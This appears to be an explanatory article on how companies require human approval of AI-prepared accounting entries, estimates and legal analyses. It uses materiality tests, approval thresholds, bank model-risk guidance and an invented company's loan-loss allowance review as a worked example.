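# Human approval of AI-driven financial and legal decisions: materiality, thresholds and committees

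## How companies approve decisions and where AI now takes part

Human approval of AI-driven decisions means holding an AI system's output, such as an accounting entry, a credit decision or a contract, until an authorized person approves it. Companies built this practice from controls they had long before they used AI. They made one employee check another's work, limited what each manager could commit the company to, and sent the largest decisions to committees and boards. Companies designed those controls for work prepared by people, but an AI system can prepare thousands of items in the time an accountant takes to prepare a few, and its mistakes follow a different pattern.

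### Approval before AI

The power to act for a company generally starts with its board of directors. The board keeps some decisions for itself and delegates the rest to the chief executive, who delegates some of them to other staff. Companies record these powers in a delegation of authority, a table of who may approve what and up to what amount. It covers payments, purchases, contracts, write-offs of bad debts and often journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts. The limits normally belong to the job, so a new controller (the head of accounting) has the previous one's limit from the first day. Companies commonly forbid staff to split a purchase into smaller orders that each fit under a limit. They also send some matters, such as a loan to a director, to the board whatever the amount.

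Take Brackwell, an invented company that serves as the running example. Its shares trade on a stock exchange, its revenue is $2 billion a year and its income before tax is $100 million. A much simplified version of its delegation of authority looks like this:

| Who approves | Up to |
|---|---|
| Accounting manager | $50,000 |
| Controller | $1 million |
| Finance committee, with the chief financial officer in the chair | $10 million |
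| Board of directors | Any amount |

A request is passed up the table until it reaches someone whose limit covers it. If Brackwell wants to settle a supplier's claim for $3 million, the accounting manager passes the request to the controller, who cannot approve it either and takes it to the finance committee with a recommendation. Managers also escalate items that are small but unusual, or that two people disagree about. When a matter reaches the board, the directors usually read a summary and rely on people below them to have checked the figures. In a listed US company, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must also personally certify the periodic financial reports.

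Segregation of duties is the rule that no one person may both prepare and approve the same transaction. Many companies go further and have different people authorise a transaction, record it, hold the money or goods, and compare the records afterwards. If one clerk at Brackwell could add a supplier to the payment system, enter an invoice from that supplier and release the money, the clerk could invent a supplier and collect the payments. If these jobs were split, the theft would take two people. The rule also helps catch honest mistakes, provided the second person actually checks the transaction.

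In everyday accounting, one person prepares a journal entry and another reviews it. The preparer chooses the accounts and the amount and attaches evidence, such as an invoice and a delivery note. The reviewer compares the entry with the evidence, asks about anything odd, and either posts the entry or sends it back. Review usually takes much less time than preparation, partly because reviewers rely on what they know about preparers, such as who is careful, who is new, and who tends to make mistakes with foreign currencies.

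Someone reviewing AI output has little of that to rely on. COSO, the US committee whose internal-control framework many listed companies follow, advises in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) treating each output as a claim that still needs validation, because these systems can produce wrong answers that sound confident.

### What AI does in finance and legal departments

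In accounting, AI has mostly taken on the preparer's role. It proposes journal entries and carries out reconciliations, which compare two records that should agree, such as supplier invoices and purchase orders. It also drafts forecasts and estimates, the figures in the accounts that require judgment because they can't be looked up. Some companies use AI agents, which carry out several steps with little human input. COSO gives the example of an agent that pulls the balances, runs the reconciliations, assigns the follow-up work and compiles a package for a person to review.

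Lenders use AI to write credit proposals, the documents on which a credit officer decides whether to lend. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a medium-sized regional bank that built such a tool for small-business loans. The tool cut the time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It extracted financial data with an accuracy of more than 80%, and credit officers rated more than 70% of the generated text as valuable reference material. Up to a fifth of the extracted data could therefore be wrong, so the bank still needs officers to check it against the borrower's documents, and faster drafting does not by itself shorten that work.

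Legal departments use AI to read and draft documents. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team had a system search supplier contracts for "termination for convenience" clauses, which let a party end a contract without giving a reason. The system did well on clean PDF files and much worse on scanned faxes. The team began routing low-confidence results to a person and required reviewers to confirm the extracted information before anyone based a legal decision on it. Lawyers also use general-purpose chatbots for first drafts of contracts and court filings. TechInformed, a trade publication, reported on a study that classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. Legal and regulatory work and financial and tax tasks each had a substantial number of users but generated fewer messages than technical writing or message drafting.

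Estimates of AI use among companies depend a good deal on how it is measured. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that 18% of firms had AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The rate was 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. Two thirds of the firms with AI used it only to assist with tasks, without replacing any. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the 18% with an estimate of 78% from a survey by its Atlanta bank, which weights firms by workforce size. Weighting the Census figure in this way raises it only to 32%, so weighting explains only part of the gap. The two surveys probably also reach different firms and ask different questions.

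Finance departments seem to be some way behind. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that 4.7% of enterprises used AI for accounting or financial management in 2025, compared with 7.8% for administrative processes. Small firms make up much of this count, so it probably understates the rate among companies as large as Brackwell.

Brackwell has an AI system that proposes 8,000 small journal entries a month, averaging $2,000 each. It also drafts a few large estimates and handles a steady stream of contracts. An average small entry is one twenty-fifth of the accounting manager's limit, so nobody above the manager would expect to see it. Together, the small entries total $16 million a month, which is more than the finance committee may approve.

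The delegation of authority weighs items one at a time. That works tolerably well when many people prepare the entries and make unrelated mistakes, some of which cancel out. An AI system can make the same mistake in every similar item. Suppose Brackwell's system records an ordinary expense as an asset in 5% of the small entries. That is 400 entries and $800,000 a month, or $9.6 million over a year, and income before tax is too high by nearly a tenth even though every entry sat far below the lowest limit in the table. (Whether an error would matter to a reasonable investor is the question accountants call materiality.)

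### Four things a person may approve

"A human approved it" can mean several things, and companies that report human approval do not always say which. COSO's guidance gives an example of each. Two of these examples involve a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely an output is to be right.

| What the person approves | What the approval permits | Example from COSO |
|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | AI may do this job, within stated limits | A committee drawn from legal, compliance, IT, risk management and business operations approves high-impact uses |
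| A model | This version may go into service | The control owner and the reviewers sign off a retrained expense-monitoring model after testing it beside the old one |
| A single output | This entry, estimate or extracted clause may take effect | A person decides on each match that a reconciliation system has held back |
| A change to a threshold | More outputs, or fewer, may take effect without a person | Several people approve any change to the confidence score above which the system posts entries by itself |

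The amount of money affected by a single approval varies widely. A reviewer who wrongly approves one of Brackwell's small entries misposts about $2,000. A manager who lowers the confidence threshold so that another 1,000 entries a month post without review exempts $2 million a month from checking, and may never look at any of those entries. COSO lists "threshold creep", the gradual loosening of such settings, among the risks of automated posting. It recommends that several people approve each change, and that companies log the evidence for it and sample later postings to confirm that they are still accurate. It also applies segregation of duties to the settings, so whoever can configure the AI should not approve or review its outputs.

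Even careful review of individual outputs misses some errors. COSO describes an accounting team that let AI record accruals, which are costs a company enters in its accounts before the invoice arrives, based on past invoice patterns. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the system missed the change and recorded no accrual for the month. Someone reviewing the outputs could not have rejected the error because there was no entry to review. The team found the omission only at the end of the month, when it compared actual figures with expected ones, and the accounts closed late. Afterwards the controller began reviewing the logic behind the accruals at every close, in effect reapproving the model each month. COSO does not name the company, so we can use the case to understand how such an error happens but not to estimate how common it is.

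Approval of a model can also become outdated. The legal team had tested its clause-finding system and fixed its trouble with faxes, but performance fell after a supplier updated the software that turns scanned pages into text. Quarterly monitoring detected the drop and the team restored the old version within 24 hours, though a quarterly check could have left the fault in place for nearly three months.

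The categories overlap when the output is itself a rule. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank whose AI agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live. Each approval formally covers a single output, but a careless one does the same kind of damage as a careless change to a threshold, because the bank processes millions of payments a day and the agent has helped to write or update three quarters of its card fraud rules.

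### In the loop and on the loop

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, an AI output takes effect only after a person approves it. In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Financial Stability Board's draft makes a similar distinction. It describes human-in-the-loop as "human approval of all decisions made by AI", suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. In the draft, human-on-the-loop means that a person intervenes occasionally or only when necessary, for example when an output has a low confidence score.

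The term "human-in-the-loop" is used inconsistently, which can mislead. COSO applies it to anything from redoing the AI's work in full to checking a sample of exceptions. A company that lets its system post entries and inspects a few of them a week later could therefore say it has a human in the loop under COSO's usage, but not under the Financial Stability Board's, because the entries are already in the accounts when a person first sees them.

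A person in the loop also needs to be able to refuse. The Financial Stability Board calls oversight meaningful when people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Brackwell's accounting manager may have the authority to reject an entry but lack the incentive if the company measures managers by how quickly they close the books.

Having a person approve everything would be expensive for Brackwell. At three minutes each, reviewing 8,000 entries takes 400 hours a month, the full working time of two or three people, and three minutes is not long to find and read an invoice. The large estimates and contracts are few enough for a person to approve each one before it takes effect, and mistakes in them are costly enough to justify doing so. For the small entries, it makes more sense for the system to post those with a high confidence score, while someone monitors the totals and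 the error rate, and to hold the rest for a reviewer.

Regulators have moved towards similar mixtures for AI agents. In its final guidance of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board calls on financial firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

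## When an amount or a decision is material

A company that wants to require human approval based on risk has to decide which AI outputs matter enough to need it. Accountants and securities lawyers already use a test of this kind, called materiality. Lawyers apply other tests to lawsuits, and banks apply another to their statistical models. These tests can give different results for the same AI output.

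### The reasonable investor

The legal test for materiality comes from a dispute over a takeover. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries from its founder and his family and placed five nominees on its board. The board then approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National, and the shareholders agreed to it after receiving a proxy statement, which a company uses to ask shareholders for their votes. Northway, a shareholder, sued, claiming that the statement left out facts about how far National already controlled TSC and unfavourable information from an investment bank about the terms.

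In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court set the test for facts left out of a proxy statement. Such a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would treat it as important to their vote, even if knowing it would not have changed how they voted. None of the omissions in the case was so obviously important that a judge could settle the matter without a trial, so the Court sent it back to the lower courts. The Court rejected the appeals court's looser test, which covered any fact a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. It worried that managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A company that holds every AI output for approval creates much the same problem for its reviewers, who must find the important outputs among the trivial ones.

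The Court has since refused to replace this test with a numerical threshold. In Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011), a drug manufacturer argued that reports of side effects were material only if they revealed a statistically significant increase in risk. The justices rejected that rule, as the law firm Proskauer explains, and again asked whether the missing fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available to investors.

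### Five per cent as a starting point

Accountants still find numerical thresholds convenient. Under the best-known rule of thumb, an error of less than 5% is immaterial unless the circumstances are egregious, such as theft by senior managers. In the late 1990s the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies in the US, became concerned that some companies were abusing this reasoning. It said more of them were using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their reported earnings.

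SEC staff responded with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which describes a company whose errors overstated its net income and earnings per share by 4%. Its managers and auditor concluded that the errors could stand because no item was wrong by more than 5%. The staff disagreed. They had no objection to 5% as a first step, but they called calculating the percentage "only the beginning of an analysis" and found no basis in law or the accounting literature for relying on it alone.

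The staff drew on earlier work by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards. The board had considered issuing numerical guides to materiality but decided against it, reasoning that only people who have all the facts can judge materiality properly. It knew of one study that found little uniformity among auditors' judgments, and another that found a rule of 5% to 10% of net income was widely used.

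If judging materiality takes all the facts, neither an AI system that posts entries nor the person who reviews them is well placed to do it. The system has the invoice, the amount and the account, but not analysts' expectations for the quarter or the company's promises to its bank, unless someone supplies them. A junior reviewer may not know these things either.

The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and is not a Commission rule. The text in the Federal Register (1999) limits it to evaluating errors that someone has already found, and the staff did not offer it as definitive guidance on materiality in other contexts. A company that uses 5% to decide which AI outputs to check in advance is therefore using the figure for a different purpose. The bulletin seems to have lasted well for its intended use. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that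 experts at a meeting in the bulletin's 25th year thought so, although one of them was Lynn Turner, the former SEC chief accountant who designed it.

### Brackwell's three figures

Auditors turn the idea of materiality into amounts of money before they start testing a company's accounts. Brackwell's finance team makes the same calculation for its own use:

| Figure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
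| Overall materiality | 5% of income before tax ($100 million) | $5 million |
| Performance materiality | 75% of overall materiality | $3.75 million |
| Clearly trivial line | 5% of overall materiality | $250,000 |

Overall materiality is the size at which an error in the accounts as a whole would normally matter to investors. Performance materiality is the lower figure auditors use to plan their tests. The $1.25 million gap between the two leaves room for undetected errors and for small errors that add up. Auditors keep a running list of the errors they find, but they can leave off any below the "clearly trivial" threshold.

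All three percentages are matters of judgment. US auditing standards require the auditor to express overall materiality as an amount and to consider earnings and other circumstances, but they prescribe no percentage. The international standards mention 5% of pre-tax profit only as an illustration. For performance materiality, which the US standards call "tolerable misstatement", the auditor must choose an amount low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors are unlikely to add up to a material amount. Auditors commonly set it between 50% and 75% of overall materiality, and lower for a client with a history of mistakes. The clearly trivial threshold must be low enough that errors below it would not matter even in combination.

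Brackwell's figures depend heavily on the team's choices. If the team started from 0.5% of revenue, overall materiality would be $10 million. If it kept the pre-tax base but set performance materiality at 50%, performance materiality would fall to $2.5 million. The figures also go out of date as income changes. If income before tax dropped to $60 million, the same percentages would give overall materiality of $3 million, performance materiality of $2.25 million and a threshold for trivial errors of $150,000. Someone would have to update the AI system's settings, or it would keep treating a $200,000 error as trivial.

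Materiality applies to the size of errors, whereas the delegation of authority applies to the size of transactions. Brackwell's finance committee may approve a $10 million purchase, twice overall materiality, but if the accountants record it correctly, the accounts contain no error. If the AI system drafts a $40 million provision for warranty repairs that could easily be 10% too low, the plausible error is $4 million, which exceeds performance materiality. When a company classifies an AI output, it should compare materiality with how wrong the output could be, and the face value of the transaction is often a poor guide to that. If Brackwell's system recorded $800,000 of ordinary expenses as assets each month, the accumulated error would pass performance materiality in the fifth month and overall materiality in the seventh.

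### Small errors that matter

The SEC staff listed circumstances in which an error well below 5% may still be material. Four of them are easy to illustrate with Brackwell, assuming that it has 50 million shares and pays tax at 25%:

| Effect of the error | How it could arise at Brackwell | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a missed forecast | Analysts expect earnings of $1.50 a share. Brackwell reports $1.50, but the correct figure is $1.49 | $800,000 |
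| Turns a loss into a profit | In a bad year Brackwell loses $100,000 but reports a profit of $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Hides a breach of a loan covenant (a condition in a loan agreement) | The bank requires operating earnings of at least $150 million. Brackwell reports $150.3 million, but the correct figure is $149.9 million | $400,000 |
| Raises executive pay | The chief executive earns a bonus if income before tax reaches $100 million. The correct figure is $99.95 million | $50,000 |

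The largest of these errors is less than a fifth of overall materiality, and the error that triggers the bonus is below even the clearly trivial threshold. Wrongly recording one month of expenses as assets would be enough to hide the missed forecast. The percentage method also works poorly in the bad year, because five per cent of an income close to zero is almost nothing. Accountants in that position usually switch to another base, such as revenue. An error of $300,000 looks negligible against Brackwell's $2 billion of revenue, although it determines whether the company reports a profit.

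The staff's list also includes errors that mask a change in a trend, affect compliance with regulations, conceal an unlawful transaction, or concern a part of the business that is significant to its operations or profits. The staff did not regard the list as complete. If managers expect, from past experience, that news of a known error would move the share price sharply, they should also take that into account.

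Another consideration is whether the item can be measured precisely. If the AI system reads an invoice for $300,000 and posts $330,000, the entry is wrong. If it estimates warranty costs at $330,000 and an experienced accountant would have said $300,000, both may be reasonable. The staff warned companies to be especially careful about offsetting an error in an estimate with an error in an item that can be measured precisely.

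Two errors may cancel out in profit and still mislead investors. Suppose Brackwell sells some goods on commission, and its AI system records the full price as revenue and the supplier's share as a cost. If this adds $150 million to both, revenue is about 8% too high but profit is correct, so a reviewer who checked only profit would find nothing wrong. The staff gave a similar example and concluded that accounts with materially overstated revenue are misleading even if overstated expenses cancel the effect on earnings.

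Companies can also break the law through immaterial errors. Listed US companies must keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", judged by what would satisfy prudent officials running their own affairs. The SEC staff suggested considering an error's significance, how it arose, what it would cost to correct, and how clear the accounting rules are. In their view, insignificant errors that arise from the normal running of systems generally do not breach the duty. However, leaving a known error in place is seldom reasonable when correcting it would be cheap, and small deliberate errors made to manage earnings may be unlawful.

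AI posting errors that are tolerated at first could quickly become unacceptable. A scattering of wrong $2,000 entries resembles any other system fault while nobody at Brackwell knows about it. Once the controller has seen the pattern and could stop it by changing a setting, leaving it alone is much harder to defend. The company cannot protect itself by not looking for errors, because the same law requires internal controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions are recorded properly.

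### Lawsuits

In legal work, a single word may determine how a company reports a possible loss. The US accounting standard on loss contingencies, ASC 450-20, sorts possible losses by likelihood. If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount, it must accrue the loss, meaning it enters the loss in the accounts before paying it. If the company can estimate only a range, and no figure within it is a better estimate than the others, it accrues the lowest. If the loss is only "reasonably possible", meaning more than remote but less than likely, the company does not accrue it but describes the matter in the notes to the accounts, with an estimate of the possible loss or a statement that it cannot make one. The company must also disclose a probable loss that it cannot estimate. A remote loss generally requires neither an accrual nor a note, and the standard does not apply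 to immaterial items.

Suppose a customer sues Brackwell for $30 million over faulty equipment. The company's lawyers think a loss is probable and estimate it at between $4 million and $12 million, with no figure in that range more likely than another. Brackwell accrues $4 million and discloses that it could lose up to $8 million more. If the lawyers instead rely on an AI summary of the case that omits a damaging email, and they call the loss only reasonably possible, Brackwell accrues nothing, even though nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. The standard attaches no percentages to its terms, so an AI system's estimate of a 60% chance of losing doesn't settle whether the loss is probable. A person still has to make that judgment and be able to defend it.

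SEC rules on legal proceedings use different thresholds. Item 103 of Regulation S-K, last substantially amended in 2020, requires a listed company to describe material pending proceedings in its reports, apart from routine litigation. The company may leave out a case that is mainly a claim for damages if the amount, without interest and costs, is no more than 10% of its current assets (cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within about a year). If Brackwell has current assets of $600 million, the threshold is $60 million, and the customer's $30 million claim is below it. The lawsuit therefore needs an accrual and a note under ASC 450-20 but no description under Item 103.

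Under Item 103, a company must add together the amounts involved in cases that raise largely the same issues. If two more customers sued Brackwell for $20 million each over the same fault, the total would be $70 million and the company would lose the exemption. This could easily happen with AI drafting, since a system that writes a defective clause may put it in many contracts.

Environmental cases have a much lower threshold. When a government body is a party, a company must describe the case unless it reasonably expects a penalty of less than $300,000. The company can choose and disclose a higher threshold, up to the lower of $1 million or 1% of current assets. At Brackwell, the ceiling would be $1 million. An expected penalty of $400,000 could require a description even though it is 8% of overall materiality.

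### Model materiality in banks

US bank regulators apply the word "materiality" to a whole model rather than to an error. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules without such theory.

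A model's materiality depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's decisions, which the bank can often measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that depends on the model. Purpose is qualitative, and the regulators generally see more risk in a model that helps a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Either can make a model highly material, so a model that covers a small portfolio may still need rigorous oversight because of its purpose. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to keep track of it and watch for changes that would make it material.

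A model's materiality is separate from how likely it is to be wrong. The Federal Reserve calls the risk from a model's complexity, assumptions and data "inherent risk", and considers it together with materiality to judge the overall risk. A sound model can still be risky if people use it for something it was not built to do. Banks should also consider risk across models, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions and fail together. The guidance also asks for effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change.

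The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. The FDIC's wording is slightly narrower. In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it says it will not criticise a bank for non-compliance "alone". Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

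A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. A bank can use the guidance for a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applicants, but not for a generative tool that writes the credit proposal. For anything outside the guidance, the regulators say only that the bank's own risk management should determine the controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticized this for leaving bankers to resolve many of their concerns themselves, especially about AI agents.

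The complaint seems fair if limited to the April guidance. The OCC wrote in the accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". No such request had come to light by early December 2026. But PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations.

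In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. It suggests classifying uses of AI by their potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the AI, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

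The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors that a bank may weigh, including whether it can reverse a decision, how the decision would affect customers and what the system has permission to do. As the firm points out, the OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, but it indicates what examiners are likely to ask about.

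### Where the tests disagree

Brackwell can use the banking idea of model materiality even though it is not a bank. An average small AI entry is less than a hundredth of the clearly trivial threshold, but the system that proposes these entries handles $192 million a year and feeds the published accounts. Both its exposure and its purpose therefore make it highly material.

A model can also have low model materiality and still cause an error that exceeds overall materiality. Suppose an accountant at Brackwell uses a general-purpose chatbot once, to draft a memo on whether a small subsidiary has lost value. Brackwell hardly depends on the chatbot, so its model materiality is low. But if an error in the memo leads the company not to write off $6 million, the resulting misstatement exceeds overall materiality. An inventory of the company's important models might not include the chatbot.

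A payment program that follows fixed rules falls outside the Federal Reserve's definition of a model. By the OCC's reasoning, it may still warrant tighter control than an advanced drafting tool, because the payment program can send money out of the company. Refusing a customer $2,000 of credit may matter a great deal to the customer, even though it is trivial to Brackwell's investors.

### Questions for classifying an AI output

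Brackwell can combine these tests by asking the questions below in order, stopping at the first answer that makes the output material. The controller is probably the right person to answer them, because the answers depend on forecasts, loan terms and pending claims that a junior reviewer may not know. No standard prescribes the order or the cut-offs, which are Brackwell's own choices.

1. Would the output settle something important about a particular person, such as whether a customer gets credit? If so, it is material whatever the amount.
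2. Could an error in the output hide a missed forecast, turn a loss into a profit, conceal a breach of a covenant or a regulation, raise executive pay or cover up an unlawful transaction? If so, it is material even below $250,000. The controller should check how close the current figures are to each of these points.
3. Does the output affect whether Brackwell accrues or discloses a legal claim? If so, it is material when the possible loss exceeds $3.75 million, or when the case meets a disclosure threshold in Item 103.
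4. How large could the error be in any line of the accounts, before offsetting it against other errors? Above $3.75 million, the output is material. Brackwell uses performance materiality here, rather than the full $5 million, to leave room for errors that it has not found.
5. Would the output have an effect that is hard to reverse, such as a payment to an outsider or a signed contract? If so, it is material when more than $250,000 is at stake.
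6. If none of these applies, is the possible error below $250,000? If so, the single output is trivial. If not, it is intermediate, and the company's approval threshold determines whether a person must see it.
7. Does the same system produce many similar outputs? If so, the controller should ask questions 2 to 6 again about a full year of them. When the year's outputs are material but each one is trivial, as with the small journal entries, a senior person should approve the model and its settings.

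## Human sign-off on figures in the financial statements

Several people usually sign off on an estimate before it reaches the published accounts. Suppose Brackwell owns a small bank that lends to businesses buying Brackwell's equipment. Every quarter the bank estimates how much of the money it has lent won't be repaid. This figure, the allowance for loan losses, reduces the reported value of the loans, and any increase in it reduces Brackwell's profit. US accounting rules require the allowance to cover expected losses over the remaining life of the loans, so the bank has to forecast several years ahead.

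The bank has $600 million of loans. A machine-learning model estimates that borrowers who owe 6% of that money will default, and that the bank will lose half of what they owe. The allowance is therefore $600 million × 6% × 50%, or $18 million. If the true default rate were 1.25 percentage points higher, the allowance would be too low by $3.75 million, which is Brackwell's performance materiality. An error of about 1.7 points would take it past overall materiality of $5 million. The estimate is clearly material, so these people sign it:

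| Step | Who signs | What that person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Data check | Loan accountant | The model's input file and the loan ledger |
| Manual adjustment | The bank's credit risk manager | The model's output, recent late payments and a memo that a generative AI tool has drafted |
| Review | Brackwell's controller | The adjusted estimate for each type of borrower, and the memo |
| Approval | Finance committee | A short summary and the controller's recommendation |
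| Posting | Accounting manager | The approved amount and the journal entry |
| Certification | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The finished report and assurances from their staff |
| Audit | Partner at the audit firm | The records of the earlier steps and the audit team's own tests |

### From the model to the ledger

The loan accountant checks that the model has received all the loans and that their details are right. Suppose a transfer between two systems drops $40 million of loans on which the bank has let borrowers postpone payments. If a fifth of that money is likely to default and the bank would recover half of what defaults, the allowance is $4 million too low, and the figure would still look believable. The accountant can find the gap in minutes by comparing the file's total with the ledger's. The totals can match even when loan details are out of date, so the accountant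 also traces a sample of loans back to their agreements. In an example from COSO, a finance team's AI-generated cash-flow scenario used payment terms from a customer's previous contract.

The credit risk manager then considers what the model may have left out. Builders have begun paying late, so the manager proposes adding $3 million for construction loans, which brings the allowance to $21 million. Bankers call this adjustment an overlay. It is probably the easiest part of the estimate to manipulate, since it depends mostly on judgment. If Brackwell were about to miss analysts' forecasts by a cent a share, cutting the overlay by $800,000 would hide the miss. The manager could also double-count the late payments if the model's data already include them. The memo offers little protection against either problem, because a generative tool can produce an equally fluent justification for $1 million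 or $3 million. COSO recommends requiring sources for all material outputs from such tools and recording any disagreement among reviewers.

Before opening the estimate, the controller works out a rough expectation for each type of borrower from past losses and industry news. The controller then investigates any difference of more than $1 million between the expectation and the estimate.

| Borrowers | Loans | Proposed allowance | Controller's expectation | Difference |
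|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $200 million | $10 million | $9.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Farming | $250 million | $5 million | $8 million | −$3 million |
| Haulage | $150 million | $6 million | $4 million | +$2 million |
| Total | $600 million | $21 million | $21.5 million | −$0.5 million |

The total gives the controller no reason to investigate, but farming and haulage both exceed the limit. The haulage figure is reasonable, because two large hauliers have just gone bankrupt. The farming figure is too low. Most of the farmers repay once a year, after the harvest, so their records show no missed monthly payments and the model scores them as safer than they are. The controller sends the estimate back, and the credit risk manager adds $3 million for farming, which brings the allowance to $24 million.

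The allowance stood at $15 million before, so Brackwell has to record an expense of $9 million, which is within the finance committee's limit. The committee sees only a few pages and could easily accept the figure because the controller has signed it. It can add to the review by asking what the controller changed and how large the allowance would be if the economy did worse than the bank expects. The chief financial officer, who chairs the committee, will also certify the accounts later and should not count that certification as a second opinion.

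Posting the entry takes no judgment but can still go wrong. If someone posts it from the earlier version of the estimate, the company records an expense of $6 million instead of $9 million, and the controller's work is wasted. The accounting manager prevents this by comparing the entry with the committee's minutes.

### What a signature proves

The controller's signature would look the same after thirty seconds of work as after two days. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, warned in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works.

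The alert followed poor inspection results. In its 2010 inspections, the PCAOB found that audit firms lacked enough evidence for their opinions on companies' internal controls in 46 of 309 audits. In 39 of those 46, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the financial statements. Inspectors often cited weak testing of management reviews. The figures are old and come from eight large firms, so they are weak evidence of how often auditors make these mistakes now.

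Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting, a review control has to be precise enough to prevent or detect a material error in time. The staff alert lists what affects precision, and most of it applies directly to Brackwell's allowance:

- **Level of detail.** Reviewing each type of borrower exposed an error that the total concealed.
- **Criteria for investigation.** The controller looks into differences above $1 million. With a limit of $4.9 million, just under overall materiality, the controller would have ignored the farming loans, and several such errors could have added up to a material one.
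- **Predictability.** The controller's expectation has to be reasonably good. If it could itself be wrong by $4 million, it cannot expose a $3 million error.
- **Connection to the risk.** Checking that customers really owe the money does not establish whether they can repay it.
- **Purpose.** A review designed to find errors is more precise than one that only identifies and explains differences. This matters more with generative AI, which can supply a plausible explanation for almost any difference.
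- **Consistency.** A review that takes place every quarter is generally more precise than an occasional one.

The reviewer also needs competence and authority. A junior accountant might notice the farming figure but not know how farmers repay loans, or not dare to send the estimate back to a senior manager.

An auditor can test whether the controller's review worked by picking a quarter, obtaining the information the controller used, repeating the analysis and checking whether the same differences appear. AS 2201 ranks types of test by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective.

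The controller therefore has to leave a record that someone else can follow. An auditor can learn almost nothing from "Reviewed and agreed, 12 January". In a useful note, the controller would record that farming was $3 million below expectation, that they asked for the repayment schedules of 50 loans and found that 40 were annual, and that the credit risk manager then raised the allowance. The controller should also explain why they accepted the haulage figure. Otherwise the auditor can't tell whether the controller investigated a difference or overlooked it.

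Auditors may not infer that a control works merely because they found no errors in the accounts. Likewise, a company can have a material weakness without any misstatement, because a material weakness is a flaw in the controls that creates a reasonable possibility of a material error going undetected. If the controller had looked only at the total, Brackwell might have had a material weakness even in a quarter when the model's figure happened to be correct.

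AS 2201 generally treats an automated control as less risky than one that depends on a person, if the company properly controls the underlying technology. This is reasonable for software that applies a fixed rule, but doubtful for a generative tool, which may give different answers to the same question or change when its supplier updates it.

### What the officers certify

Once posted, the allowance becomes one of hundreds of figures in a report that Brackwell's most senior officers must sign. Their duties come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals.

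| Section | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for its controls. |
| 404(a) | Management | Assess once a year whether internal control over financial reporting is effective, and publish the conclusion |
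| 404(b) | The outside auditor, at larger companies | Give an opinion on those controls |
| 906 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify that each report containing accounts complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances, on pain of criminal penalties |

Under section 302 the officers must also tell the auditor and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls. They must report any fraud by managers or by employees with an important role in those controls, even if the amount is small.

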